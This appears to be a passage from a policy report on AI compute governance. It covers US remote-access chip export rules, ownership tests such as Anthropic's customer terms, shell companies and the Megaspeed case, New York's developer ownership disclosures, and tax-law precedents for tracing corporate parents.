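A data centre that had no restricted customers when its chips arrived may take one on later. If it starts providing significant computing power to that customer, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original export. The rule also covers American chips built into foreign servers. A foreign product containing only a small share of controlled American parts can normally fall outside the export rules, but that exemption does not apply to these servers.

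The United States is therefore regulating what a Malaysian company does in Malaysia for a Singaporean customer, on the grounds that the chips are American and the customer's parent is Chinese. This is harder to justify under the usual principles of jurisdiction than regulating American companies. But the Malaysian company has a strong reason to comply, because it will probably want more American chips.

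The same threat backs the deadline for existing services. A data centre that was already providing significant computing power to restricted customers before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The deadline is for receiving the licence, so an operator that applies promptly could still miss it if the Bureau is slow to decide. An operator with all the chips it needs could ignore the threat for a while, but chips age quickly and few operators can plan never to buy newer ones.

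The Bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, or restrictions on the companies involved. This gives host states a reason to help check their data centres' customers, even if they would rather leave the data centres alone.

### An exception that depends on what the customer does

Data centres do not need a licence for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The Bureau says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception helps Chinese companies that run shopping and video services abroad. It is hard to check, because a cluster that recommends videos could train a language model at other times, and a compute provider usually can't see a customer's data or code.

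A provider might notice the difference, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy in a distinctive pattern. At 800 chips, the pattern would be less obvious, and the provider might have to rely on the customer's word. Ownership is easier to check than use because it is recorded in documents outside the data centre.

### Relief for American owners

A separate part of the rule depends on both location and ownership. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will be diverted elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Suppliers don't need this licence if the company the chips are for, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) states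 that this exemption comes with a monthly reporting requirement.

If an American cloud company and a Malaysian one built identical data centres in Johor, only the Malaysian company's supplier would need a licence under this part of the rule. The exemption does not cover the remote-access test, so the American company would need a licence, like any other provider, to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese-owned customer in Johor.

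This is a rare AI rule that uses ownership to reduce a burden. It could also change who owns data centres. A Malaysian investor worried about delays might sell a majority stake to an American company, or let the American company build the site instead. Malaysia would have the same chips on its territory, but foreign companies would own more of them. Governments that buy "sovereign" cloud services are trying to escape this kind of dependence.

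The rule makes a similar distinction among chip designers. Foundries that make advanced chips must presume a design is for a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. For some designers, they have fewer ways to do so, depending on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A foundry therefore has to investigate who owns its customer before it makes the chip, much as a data centre does before renting it out.

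### What counts as an ultimate parent

The remote-access rule applies a headquarters test to the company at the top of an ownership chain. It does not add up Chinese shareholders' stakes, as the 2024 law against TikTok would. The difference matters most for companies with Chinese founders but headquarters outside China.

Manus, which moved to Singapore, would not be a restricted customer just because a Chinese founder held shares in it, since a founder is a person, not a parent company. Its classification would depend on where the group actually had its headquarters. ByteDance is registered in the Cayman Islands, but the rule would still cover it if officials concluded that its headquarters were in China.

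Suppose the United States put country A on the list and Cloudco wanted to supply Devco with 32,000 H100s, about 42 times the threshold. Fund, which is in A, holds most of Holdco's shares but only 30% of the votes. If holding most of the shares made Fund a parent, Devco would be a restricted customer. If a parent needed control, the chain of companies would stop at Holdco, because the people who outvote Fund are individuals.

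Suppose instead that the restricted country were B, the founders' country of nationality. Their 55% of the votes would not make them a parent company, but if they ran Holdco from an office in B, Holdco might count as headquartered there. Devco would then be a restricted customer, and the founders could change that by moving the office. So even a rule that follows ownership can depend on the location of an office, which is fairly easy to change.

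### Objections to the rule

Much of the early criticism concerned how the government made the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Johnson notes that the government issued the 132-page text without first inviting comments. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after they had to start complying.

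Supporters thought the change was overdue. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in a press release that Chinese companies had exploited such loopholes for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

Another objection is that the government has published little evidence for its choice of countries. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), the government did not explain in the rule why each of the five presents a higher risk, or how much it could have achieved by enforcing existing controls better. The rule came out while American officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company they suspected of passing on Nvidia chips, but it does not name the company as a reason. The government may have secret evidence, so the lack of published evidence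 does not show that it chose badly, but it does make the choice hard for outsiders to assess.

More immediately, data centre operators that relied on the 2009 opinion could face penalties if the government argued that some arrangements they had thought legal had needed a licence all along. Morrison Foerster says the rule includes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely.

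The rule also fits poorly with American policy on selling chips to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the policy of selling Nvidia's H200 there creates ambiguity and will help Chinese companies build better frontier models. A sale to China and a large rental in Malaysia can now both require a licence that is reviewed case by case. But the United States keeps much more leverage after a rental, because the data centre can cut off a customer that breaks its promises, while nobody outside China can easily switch off a chip that is already there.

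Safety is a reason to permit some rentals under strict conditions. If the rule instead pushes Chinese developers to use Chinese chips in data centres at home, foreign regulators will know less about what those developers are training.

### Anthropic's terms of service

Anthropic had adopted an ownership test for its customers more than a year earlier. It did not offer its Claude models in China and several other "unsupported regions", but companies from those regions could get access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it changed its terms to exclude organisations whose ownership makes them subject to control from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. The exclusion covers any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

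Anthropic argued that such companies could be legally compelled to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and could use Anthropic's models to help develop competing ones. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. As a result of the change, Trae, a coding tool that ByteDance offers outside China, stopped providing Claude in November 2025.

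ByteDance is an easy case because it is well known to own Trae. Devco would be much harder to classify if country A were an unsupported region. Fund's stake in Devco is 36% or 60% depending on the counting method, so it could be below or above the limit. Anthropic could instead consider whether Fund controls Devco, but it would then have to examine voting rights that Devco may not want to disclose to a supplier.

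A private company can accept this uncertainty more easily than a government can, because it can turn down a doubtful customer without proving a violation, and the customer can usually buy from a competitor. But a company is also less able to find the truth. It cannot demand bank records, and it can punish a customer for lying only by ending the contract. Anthropic also gets much of its revenue through other companies' cloud marketplaces, so it must depend on those companies to know who many of its customers are.

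### Foreign nationals and the two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its Claude models, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

The directive depended on the nationality of individual users, which is much harder to check than the headquarters of a corporate customer. A wholly American-owned bank in Chicago would pass any ownership test, but it might employ a Canadian programmer and an Indian analyst. An online service may know a user's email address, payment card and approximate location without knowing their citizenship. Even the bank would have to compare its staff records with its list of Claude accounts and prevent employees from sharing accounts.

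If Anthropic could correctly identify 99% of 100,000 foreign users, it would still give access to 1,000 people the directive barred. Only switching the models off would prevent all such errors, but that would also shut out every American customer. A government that wants a developer to exclude a group therefore needs to consider whether the developer can identify its members, or it may cause a general shutdown it did not intend.

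### Whether ownership can be checked at scale

The amount of checking varies enormously between these rules.

| Rule | Whose status matters | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule | Customers using more than about 760 H100s | Headquarters of the customer or its ultimate parent | The supplier needs a licence |
| US relief in five countries | Companies receiving advanced chips | American headquarters, or an American ultimate parent | No location-based licence, but monthly reports |
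| Anthropic's terms | Every organisation that uses its models | More than 50% ownership, or other control, from an unsupported region | No service |
| June 2026 directive | Every individual user | Nationality | No access to two models |

At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year to rent. A provider can afford to spend $20,000 on lawyers and company records before accepting a customer of that size, and it will have few of them. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had more than 300,000 business customers. Spending $500 on each would have cost more than $150 million, so a company like this has to screen most customers automatically and save careful checks for the doubtful ones.

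Before the rule came out, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) advised cloud providers to expect closer checks on customers and detailed records of individual transactions if the bill became law. It is too early to know how accurate those checks will be, because the first deadline under the Bureau's rule is in February 2027. Licence applications will show only the customers that providers recognised as restricted. To estimate how many they missed, officials would have to audit a sample of the customers that providers cleared.

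A regulator enforcing a frontier safety law would have much less to check. Even if the law covered 50 companies, the regulator could examine each one's share register, voting agreements and board appointments every year. The number of companies is therefore not a serious obstacle to basing safety duties on ownership. Owners who hide their stakes could be, because even a careful regulator will get the ownership wrong if the documents are false.

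None of these rules requires anyone to make a model safer. A Chinese-owned developer that tests its models thoroughly needs the same licence as one that does no testing. But a government that can refuse a licence can usually grant it with conditions. If the United States licensed Cloudco to supply Devco, it could require Cloudco to report every training run above 10^26 operations and to suspend service if Devco withheld its test results.

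Those conditions would bind only developers with owners in disfavoured countries. An American-owned developer renting the same chips would need no such licence and so would owe no safety duties under one, however dangerous its models were. Country E could avoid that imbalance by making Cloudco identify the ultimate parent of every customer large enough to train a frontier model and report it to E's safety regulator. Cloudco would already have most of this information in its export-control files.

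## Shell companies and the tracing of real owners

Cloudco can report Devco's ultimate parent only if it can find out who that is. If the people behind Devco want to stay hidden, Cloudco may get a company name, an address and a list of shareholders that are all genuine but don't reveal who they are. Every duty that depends on ownership has this problem.

### How an owner stays off the record

Suppose a businessman in country A wants to buy a stake in Holdco secretly. He can buy the shares through a company in one country, which is owned by a company in a second, which is owned by a company in a third. All three can be shell companies, with no staff and little or no business. An investigator who starts from Holdco has to ask a different government for records at each step, and may wait months for each answer.

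The real owner can also use nominees, whose names appear on the records instead of the owner's. A nominee shareholder privately agrees to pass on the dividends and vote as instructed, and a nominee director signs what the real owner wants signed. Many countries allow both, and companies often use them for ordinary reasons, such as meeting a legal requirement to have a local director. When a nominee holds the shares, the share register correctly records who has legal title but not who gives the instructions.

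In a trust, a trustee owns the shares and manages them for other people, the beneficiaries. In a discretionary trust, the trustee also decides which beneficiaries receive anything, so none of them owns a fixed portion. The businessman can then truthfully say that he doesn't own the shares, even if he has kept the power to replace the trustee.

### Asking thousands of providers for an anonymous company

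People who want a shell company usually buy one from a corporate service provider, a firm that sets up companies for clients. Under international standards, someone should check who the client is. In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman write that whether these standards work depends mainly on the providers. The three tested providers in 2011 and 2012 by posing as customers.

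*Global Shell Games* draws on more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries. The researchers wrote as 21 invented customers, as Sharman explains in a guest post, Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). Some of the customers seemed harmless, while others looked like corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. The researchers also varied the wording. Some emails mentioned international law or penalties, for example, and others offered to pay extra. Providers were assigned emails at random, so differences in their replies showed the effect of the wording.

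The providers did not ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. A customer needs to find only one provider that doesn't ask. If each reply had an independent 22% chance of requesting no documents, a customer who received ten replies would have had about a 92% chance of finding at least one such provider.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) report in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that fewer providers replied to customers who looked corrupt. These warning signs should have made providers more careful, but compliance with the identification rules also fell. Offering to pay a premium reduced compliance too, while mentioning international law made no significant difference overall.

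In a later analysis covering 176 countries, *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) found that providers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complied significantly less than those in developing countries or tax havens. A likely reason is that rich countries had spent years pressing the havens to clean up while doing less about their own providers. Providers in tax havens also responded when an email mentioned international law. A Cayman Islands company in an AI developer's ownership chain is therefore not necessarily harder to trace than one in Delaware.

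The experiment measured what providers asked for by email. Some providers might have demanded documents later, before forming a company, and some that never replied may have been refusing. The results are also about 15 years old, and many countries have changed their rules since.

### Ownership registers

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force, a body through which governments coordinate their rules on money laundering. In 2022 it tightened its recommendation on companies. Each country should now keep beneficial owners' names in a register or have an equally efficient way for officials to find them. Any ownership threshold a country uses should be no higher than 25%. Nominees should disclose their status, and companies should not issue new bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper. The Task Force cannot fine a country, but it publishes a list of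 those with weak controls, and banks treat customers from those countries with more suspicion.

When nobody meets the threshold, banks following the standard must look for someone who controls the company by other means and, if they find no one, record a senior manager. A bank that applied this to OpenAI might well record an executive, because the OpenAI Foundation has no owners. That entry would comply with the standard but reveal almost nothing about who controls the company.

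The EU told its members to set up central registers of companies' real owners in 2015 and to open them to the public in 2018. In November 2022, in a case about Luxembourg's register, the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access because it seriously interfered with privacy and went beyond what was strictly necessary to fight money laundering. Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, quickly closed their registers to the public. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, and presumes that journalists and campaigners working on money laundering have one. Member states had until July 2026 to apply those access rules. The directive does not mention AI regulators, so legislators who want them to use the registers should say so in the law.

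The United States nearly had a register of companies' real owners but mostly abandoned it. The Treasury estimated that the Corporate Transparency Act required about 32 million companies to tell it who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, which cut its estimate to about 12,000. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report, and they need not name American owners.

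The Act would not have revealed much about the leading developers anyway. It had always exempted listed companies and any company with an American office, more than 20 full-time American employees and more than $5 million in revenue. The 2025 change matters more for companies that own stakes in developers. A Delaware company with no staff that existed only to hold such a stake would probably have had to name its owners under the original rules.

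### Checks by cloud providers

A regulator could also get ownership information from the companies that rent out chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and report foreigners who trained powerful models. It had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later. The remote-access rule of November 2026 now gives data centres a strong reason to run similar checks, though mainly to find customers linked to countries under an American arms embargo.

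A cloud provider is in some ways better placed than a company registry to find out who is behind a company. A registry typically receives a form once a year, while a provider deals with its customer for months. It sees which bank account pays the bills, who calls for technical support and where users log in. If a customer claims to be run from Singapore but all its engineers log in from Shenzhen, the provider has reason to ask questions. Users can disguise their location, but it is harder to keep up the disguise through months of payments, contracts and support calls.

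The weakness is that providers profit from the customers they are supposed to check. In the shell-company experiment, providers became less careful when a customer offered to pay more, and a customer renting 760 H100s might bring in $13 million a year. A law that relies on cloud providers therefore needs someone else to check a sample of their decisions, and it needs penalties large enough to matter against a contract of that size.

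### What New York asks developers to disclose

New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers to disclose their ownership. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Legislature, 2026), section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, lists what large developers must include in their disclosure statements from 1 January 2027.

If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer or did so at any time in the previous five years. If the company is publicly traded, the statement need only list holders of 50% or more at the time of registration. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially.

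The five-year history is the most useful part. An owner who gives shares to a cousin a month before filing will still appear as a former holder, and the regulator can ask why they gave the shares away. But the history applies only to private companies.

The rule is nearly useless for public companies because their threshold is 50%. A listed company with 100,000 shareholders, none holding more than 3%, would file an empty list. So would one with three investors at 30% each, although any two of them could outvote everyone else.

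| Developer | Holders of 5% or more | Holders of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its listing | At least Amazon and Google, and perhaps the founders' company | Nobody by economic share, but perhaps the founders' company by votes |
| OpenAI, after its 2025 restructuring | At least Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation | Nobody |
| Devco, multiplying stakes along the chain | Holdco, Cloudco and Fund | Holdco |

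Anthropic listed its shares 43 days before the law takes effect, so it appears to need only the 50% list. That list could be empty, or it could name the founders' company, which has 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to profits from its special share. The section doesn't define "interest" or "beneficially own", so it is unclear whether voting power alone counts. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, would probably not appear in either case.

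American securities law partly makes up for this, because listed companies already publish a good deal about their large shareholders. But section 1428 doesn't require the listing to be in the United States, so a developer listed on a foreign exchange with weak disclosure rules would get the same light treatment.

Founders with many votes but few shares could escape the private-company list too. Holdco's founders together have 9% of Devco when stakes are multiplied along the chain. If three founders hold equal stakes, each has 3% and none has to be listed, although together they control Holdco. Fund would be listed with 36%, even though it can't win a vote at Holdco.

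The section also requires only names. OpenAI could list Microsoft next to the Foundation without saying that the Foundation alone appoints the board. New York could fix this without a new law, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" that enforces the Act. The office could ask for each holder's votes, rights to appoint directors and agreements with other holders.

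The public may not see the ownership information. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, leaving out their contact details. The section excludes only those details, so the office could perhaps publish the ownership information too, but nothing clearly requires it to.

A developer that fails to correct false information faces the same penalty of $1,000 a day as one that doesn't file. A year of this penalty comes to $365,000, which for a developer with $500 million in revenue is like $36.50 for someone earning $50,000. The New York State Legislature also set a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to "publish or transmit a compliant document". That could include the disclosure statement, so the attorney general might be able to seek the larger penalty, but even $1 million would be cheap for an owner who badly wanted to stay hidden.

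### Megaspeed

The best-documented suspected front company in the AI industry buys chips rather than training frontier models. Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia within a few years. American officials suspect that it helped send some of them to China, which Megaspeed denies.

Singapore's company records show that Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023 (AsiaOne, *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia*, 2026). They also show that its ownership passed that month to Huang Le Limited, and in November to Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company (Liang, *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, 2026). The same man is the sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. When Liang visited Swiftdata's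 registered address, the tenant was an interior design firm that had been there for more than four years and had never heard of Swiftdata.

Megaspeed's total assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024. Its liabilities also rose to almost $3 billion, so nearly all the growth came from money it owed. An investigator might therefore learn more by finding out who lent Megaspeed money, or paid it in advance, than by reading its list of shareholders.

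The records are also a poor guide to who ran the company. Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, was managing director from March to November 2023, and neither company's filings now list her as an officer. Yet American and Singaporean officials interviewed her as chief executive when they inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, according to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). Megaspeed says she left that August. Nvidia's lawyer reportedly told a White House official that she was "not as important" in the company as she claimed (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026). If informed people disagree about how much power an executive had, a cloud provider checking a new customer is unlikely to judge this correctly from public records.

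The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that the American government opened an export-control investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and that the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it was adding seven companies, including Megaspeed and Swiftdata, to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. The order does not find that diversion took place, and the post reports no criminal charges against Megaspeed.

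Because the Affiliates Rule was suspended, the department had to name each company separately. Even under the rule, listing Megaspeed would not have covered its parent, Swiftdata.

Other claims remain allegations. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) described the case as diversion through "a network of shell companies and subsidiaries" and called 7Road a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Liang quotes Bloomberg as calling Megaspeed a spin-off of a Chinese gaming business. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, traces links through several companies to past Chinese state investment, but a past investment doesn't show who controls a company today. The Business Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China* (2026) reports that documents from businesses linked to Huang's family and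 associates list up to 764 AI servers and modules, though this doesn't establish that Megaspeed supplied them.

Megaspeed says that reviews by the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia has said investigators "debunked" the diversion claims, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Megaspeed has also hired an American law firm to inventory its chips (Cheong, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*, 2026). An inventory could show whether the chips are still in Megaspeed's data centres, but not who has been using them remotely.

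### What different checks would have found

Megaspeed is registered in Singapore, and so is its parent, Swiftdata. Megaspeed would have passed a rule based only on where its parent was registered. A rule based on the parent's actual headquarters would have raised doubts, because Swiftdata had no visible office, but it wouldn't have established where that headquarters was.

A five-year ownership history like New York's would reveal more. A statement filed in January 2027 would show that Megaspeed changed hands twice in 2023, just before it began buying chips on a huge scale. A regulator would then know which people to interview, though the ownership changes are not evidence of wrongdoing.

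Site visits can also help, although their findings are easy to misread. Reporters found an empty office in Singapore and a two-desk office in Bangkok registered to Megaspeed's Thai affiliate, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026). AsiaOne's *Megaspeed's links to rural Australian store raise fresh questions in Nvidia scandal* (2026) describes affiliates in the United States, Australia and elsewhere registered with a 29-year-old who gave a newsagent's shop as his address. A cloud company doesn't need many staff at its registered office, and plenty of honest businesses use an accountant's address. These signs justify a closer look at a company with $3 billion in assets, but applying them to every small company would produce thousands of false alarms.

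One supplier's refusal may not be enough, either. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025, but Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia products afterwards. Much of Nvidia's hardware reaches data centres through server makers, some of which sell through intermediaries (Fortune, 2025), so a customer that one seller rejects can try another.

Public blacklisting has had a faster effect. Malaysia advised data centres to cut links with the listed companies. Ten days after the announcement, The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026) reported that data centre operator DayOne had told its banks it would end its relationship with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit within 90 days. But officials can blacklist only companies they already suspect, and in this case that took about two years.

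### Other suspected fronts

Some smaller cases have gone further in court. In October 2025, a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to charges over a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, partly by falsifying shipping documents. The following month, American prosecutors charged four people over exports to China that allegedly went through Janford Realtor, a Florida company. The prosecutors said the company had never done any property business, despite its name.

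Singapore has a separate case against people it accuses of deceiving suppliers about where servers would end up. Fortune reports that the investigation began with an anonymous tip and that the government did not tie it to American export controls. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but it prosecutes fraud, so a false statement about a customer can be a crime there even if the sale was legal.

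By November 2026 the American government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to 黃. These cases are probably a small and unrepresentative sample, since they include only the schemes that investigators noticed. They also concern hidden buyers and destinations, and no case of a frontier developer concealing who owns it is as well documented.

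### Whether frontier developers are easier to trace

Frontier developers are much easier to find than ordinary shell companies. Bengio and colleagues counted only 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. A developer at that level needs data centres, well-known researchers and billions of dollars from investors who want to know who else owns the company. Its employees know who makes the decisions, and some talk to journalists.

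But a company can be easy to find even when its owners are hard to identify. Megaspeed was conspicuous too, and people were still arguing about who was behind it three years after its buying spree began. A developer could have a famous chief executive and a share register full of funds and trusts whose investors outsiders cannot identify.

Thorough investigations are affordable because there are few large developers. New York's office can recover its costs from them, and investigating 12 at $500,000 each would cost $6 million. With that budget, investigators could trace each developer's main sources of funding and ask its directors under oath whether they take instructions from anyone.

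They would also need to know when to stop tracing owners. Fund might manage the savings of 200,000 people, and naming them all would not help the regulator assess Devco's safety. It would make more sense to follow votes, rights to appoint directors and very large debts, and to ignore passive investors further up the chain. In Holdco's case, the investigation would end at the founders, unless a founder was acting for someone else.

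If a trust in country A owned part of Holdco, D's regulator still could not make the trustee open its files. But it could require Devco to obtain the information, and treat an undisclosed owner as a controller if Devco failed. That would put pressure on the founders, who could make the trust give up its shares if it did not cooperate, provided Holdco's rules allowed this.

A group that wanted to train a frontier model in secret could instead try to rent chips through shell companies. Ten shells might each rent 3,200 of the 32,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run at the American threshold. But to train one model together, the ten customers' machines would have to send one another enormous amounts of data. Cloudco could detect this traffic without reading the data. It could then treat the ten companies as one customer and refuse to continue service until it knew who was paying for them.

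## What tax law shows about following profits to the parent

Companies can often lower their taxes without hiding who owns them. A group can transfer its patents to a subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax, charge its other subsidiaries for using them, and report most of its profit where it has only a few employees. Tax authorities know who owns the subsidiary, but the profit has legally moved. Since the 1960s, they have developed several ways of following it back to the parent.

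### Taxing the parent on a subsidiary's income

Suppose Modelco is registered in country G, which has no corporate tax, and earns 100 a year by licensing the model to Saleco. Country D, where Devco has its headquarters, taxes profits at 20%. Under the traditional rules, D can't tax Modelco's profits until Modelco pays Devco a dividend, which Devco can put off for decades.

A controlled-foreign-company rule lets D tax Devco as if it had already received the money. Devco owes 20, less a credit for any tax Modelco paid in G. D doesn't have to send anyone to G, because the taxpayer is Devco, D's own company. Most of these rules cover only certain income, mainly interest, royalties and other income that a group can easily move. The original American rule, from 1962, applies when American shareholders with at least 10% each together hold more than half of a foreign company by votes or value. Eleven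 unrelated Americans with 9% each could own 99% of a company without triggering it.

The rules also depend on the parent's state being willing to use them, and it may prefer to let its own companies pay less tax abroad. In the 1990s the US Treasury let American groups choose to have many foreign subsidiaries ignored as separate companies. Payments between those subsidiaries then no longer counted for tax purposes and often escaped the rule. *The Global Minimum Tax and The Future of International Taxation* (Vella, 2025) calls this a notorious example of governments weakening their own defences against tax avoidance.

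EU law has also limited the rules. In *Cadbury Schweppes* (2006), a British group had subsidiaries in Dublin that paid tax at 10%. The EU's Court of Justice held that Britain could tax the parent on their profits only if the arrangement was wholly artificial, so it could not do so if the subsidiaries did real business in Dublin.

### When a relocated company still counts as American

A parent company can escape these rules, without moving any staff, by becoming a subsidiary. In a corporate inversion, an American company's shareholders exchange their shares for shares in a new company in, say, Bermuda, which then owns the American one.

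Congress responded in 2004 with a test based on who owns the new parent. If the old shareholders hold at least 80% of it, by vote or value, the United States treats the foreign parent as an American corporation, as Tax Notes International's *Guidance on Inversions Is a Priority* (2022) explains. If they hold at least 60% but less than 80%, the new parent counts as foreign, but the American company's taxable income cannot fall below its "inversion gain". The Tax Adviser (2012) describes this as generally the gain from transferring shares or other property as part of the move. The company therefore can't use old losses to avoid tax on that gain.

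Suppose an American company worth 85 merges with a foreign company worth 15 under a new Irish parent. The American company's shareholders receive 85% of the parent, so US tax law treats the parent as American. If the American company is worth 70 and the foreign company 30, the intermediate rule applies. If they are worth 55 and 45, neither rule applies.

Companies can't easily reach the lower percentages by selling shares to new investors during the move. *Chief Counsel Advice 201651015* (2016), from the American tax authority, the IRS, describes a case in which investors bought equity as part of a restructuring under a new foreign company. The IRS treated the steps as one transaction and left out the shares issued for cash. It therefore put the old owners' stake at 100% and treated the new company as American.

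Groups with substantial business activities in the new home country are also exempt. Since 2012, a group has needed at least a quarter of its employees, assets and income there to qualify. AI agents may make the employee part of such a test easier to meet. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that companies will be able to move more of their work as agents do more of it, because agents can switch between data centres. Devco would have to move 375 of its 1,500 employees to meet a 25% test, but only 50 if agents had reduced its staff to 200.

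The evidence on whether the inversion rules worked is mixed. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the 2004 law effectively ended moves to havens where a company did no real business. Companies then instead merged with sizeable foreign ones. When the medical device company Medtronic moved to Ireland in 2015 by buying Covidien, its old shareholders kept about 70%, below the 80% line. In April 2016 the Treasury tightened how it counted shares, and two days later the drug companies Pfizer and Allergan abandoned a $160 billion merger that would have made Pfizer an Irish company.

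Large inversions have been rare since then, but in 2017 Congress also cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and largely stopped taxing dividends from foreign subsidiaries. These changes reduced the tax savings from inverting, so it is hard to tell how much of an effect the stricter rules had. The Pfizer case is better evidence that the rules mattered, because the merger collapsed before the tax cut and the company blamed the Treasury's action.

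A safety law could copy the 80% test. Under it, D could keep treating Devco as a domestic company if Devco moved its registration and headquarters to G but kept the same shareholders. The test would not cover an outright sale, such as Meta's purchase of Manus, because the old shareholders would no longer own the company.

### The global minimum tax in numbers

The global minimum tax reduces what a group can gain by moving its profit, rather than blocking the move. More than 130 countries and territories agreed on it in 2021 through the OECD. It applies to international groups with annual revenue above €750 million and is meant to make them pay at least 15% in every country where they operate.

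Suppose a subsidiary earns 100 in a country and pays 5 in tax there. Its 5% rate is ten percentage points below the 15% minimum, so the shortfall is 10. This example omits the allowance for wages and for assets such as buildings and machines, which the real calculation subtracts first.

The rules then say who may collect the missing 10:

1. The host state, where the subsidiary earned the profit, can collect it by adopting a domestic top-up tax.
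2. If the host doesn't, the parent's state can charge the parent.
3. If neither does, other states where the group has subsidiaries or branches can collect it and share it by a formula.

The formula gives equal weight to employees and tangible assets. If one of the participating states has 60% of the relevant employees and 40% of the assets, it collects half of the missing tax, which is 5.

| Who has adopted the rules | Host collects | Parent's state collects | Other states collect | Total |
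|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| The parent's state, but not the host | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Only other states | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Nobody | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The group pays 15 in every case except the last. Vella explains that a group could reach that last case only if its parent companies were outside every state that charges parents and it had no subsidiary or branch in any state that uses either of the other two charges. A group that sells through subsidiaries in the European Union can't meet those conditions, wherever it puts its headquarters.

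The order also changes the host's incentives. A haven that charges 5% no longer attracts a large group with its low rate, because the group pays the other 10 percentage points elsewhere. By adopting the top-up tax, the haven can keep that money without becoming less competitive. Signing the agreement did not oblige countries to adopt any of these taxes, but according to CommBank's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026), more than 65 had begun to implement it by January 2026.

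Ireland kept its general corporate tax rate at 12.5% and tops it up for large groups. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that the government expects €5 billion from the top-up in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes a *Financial Times* report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. Guernsey's treasury lead told the newspaper that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and companies may still be waiting to see how the rules develop.

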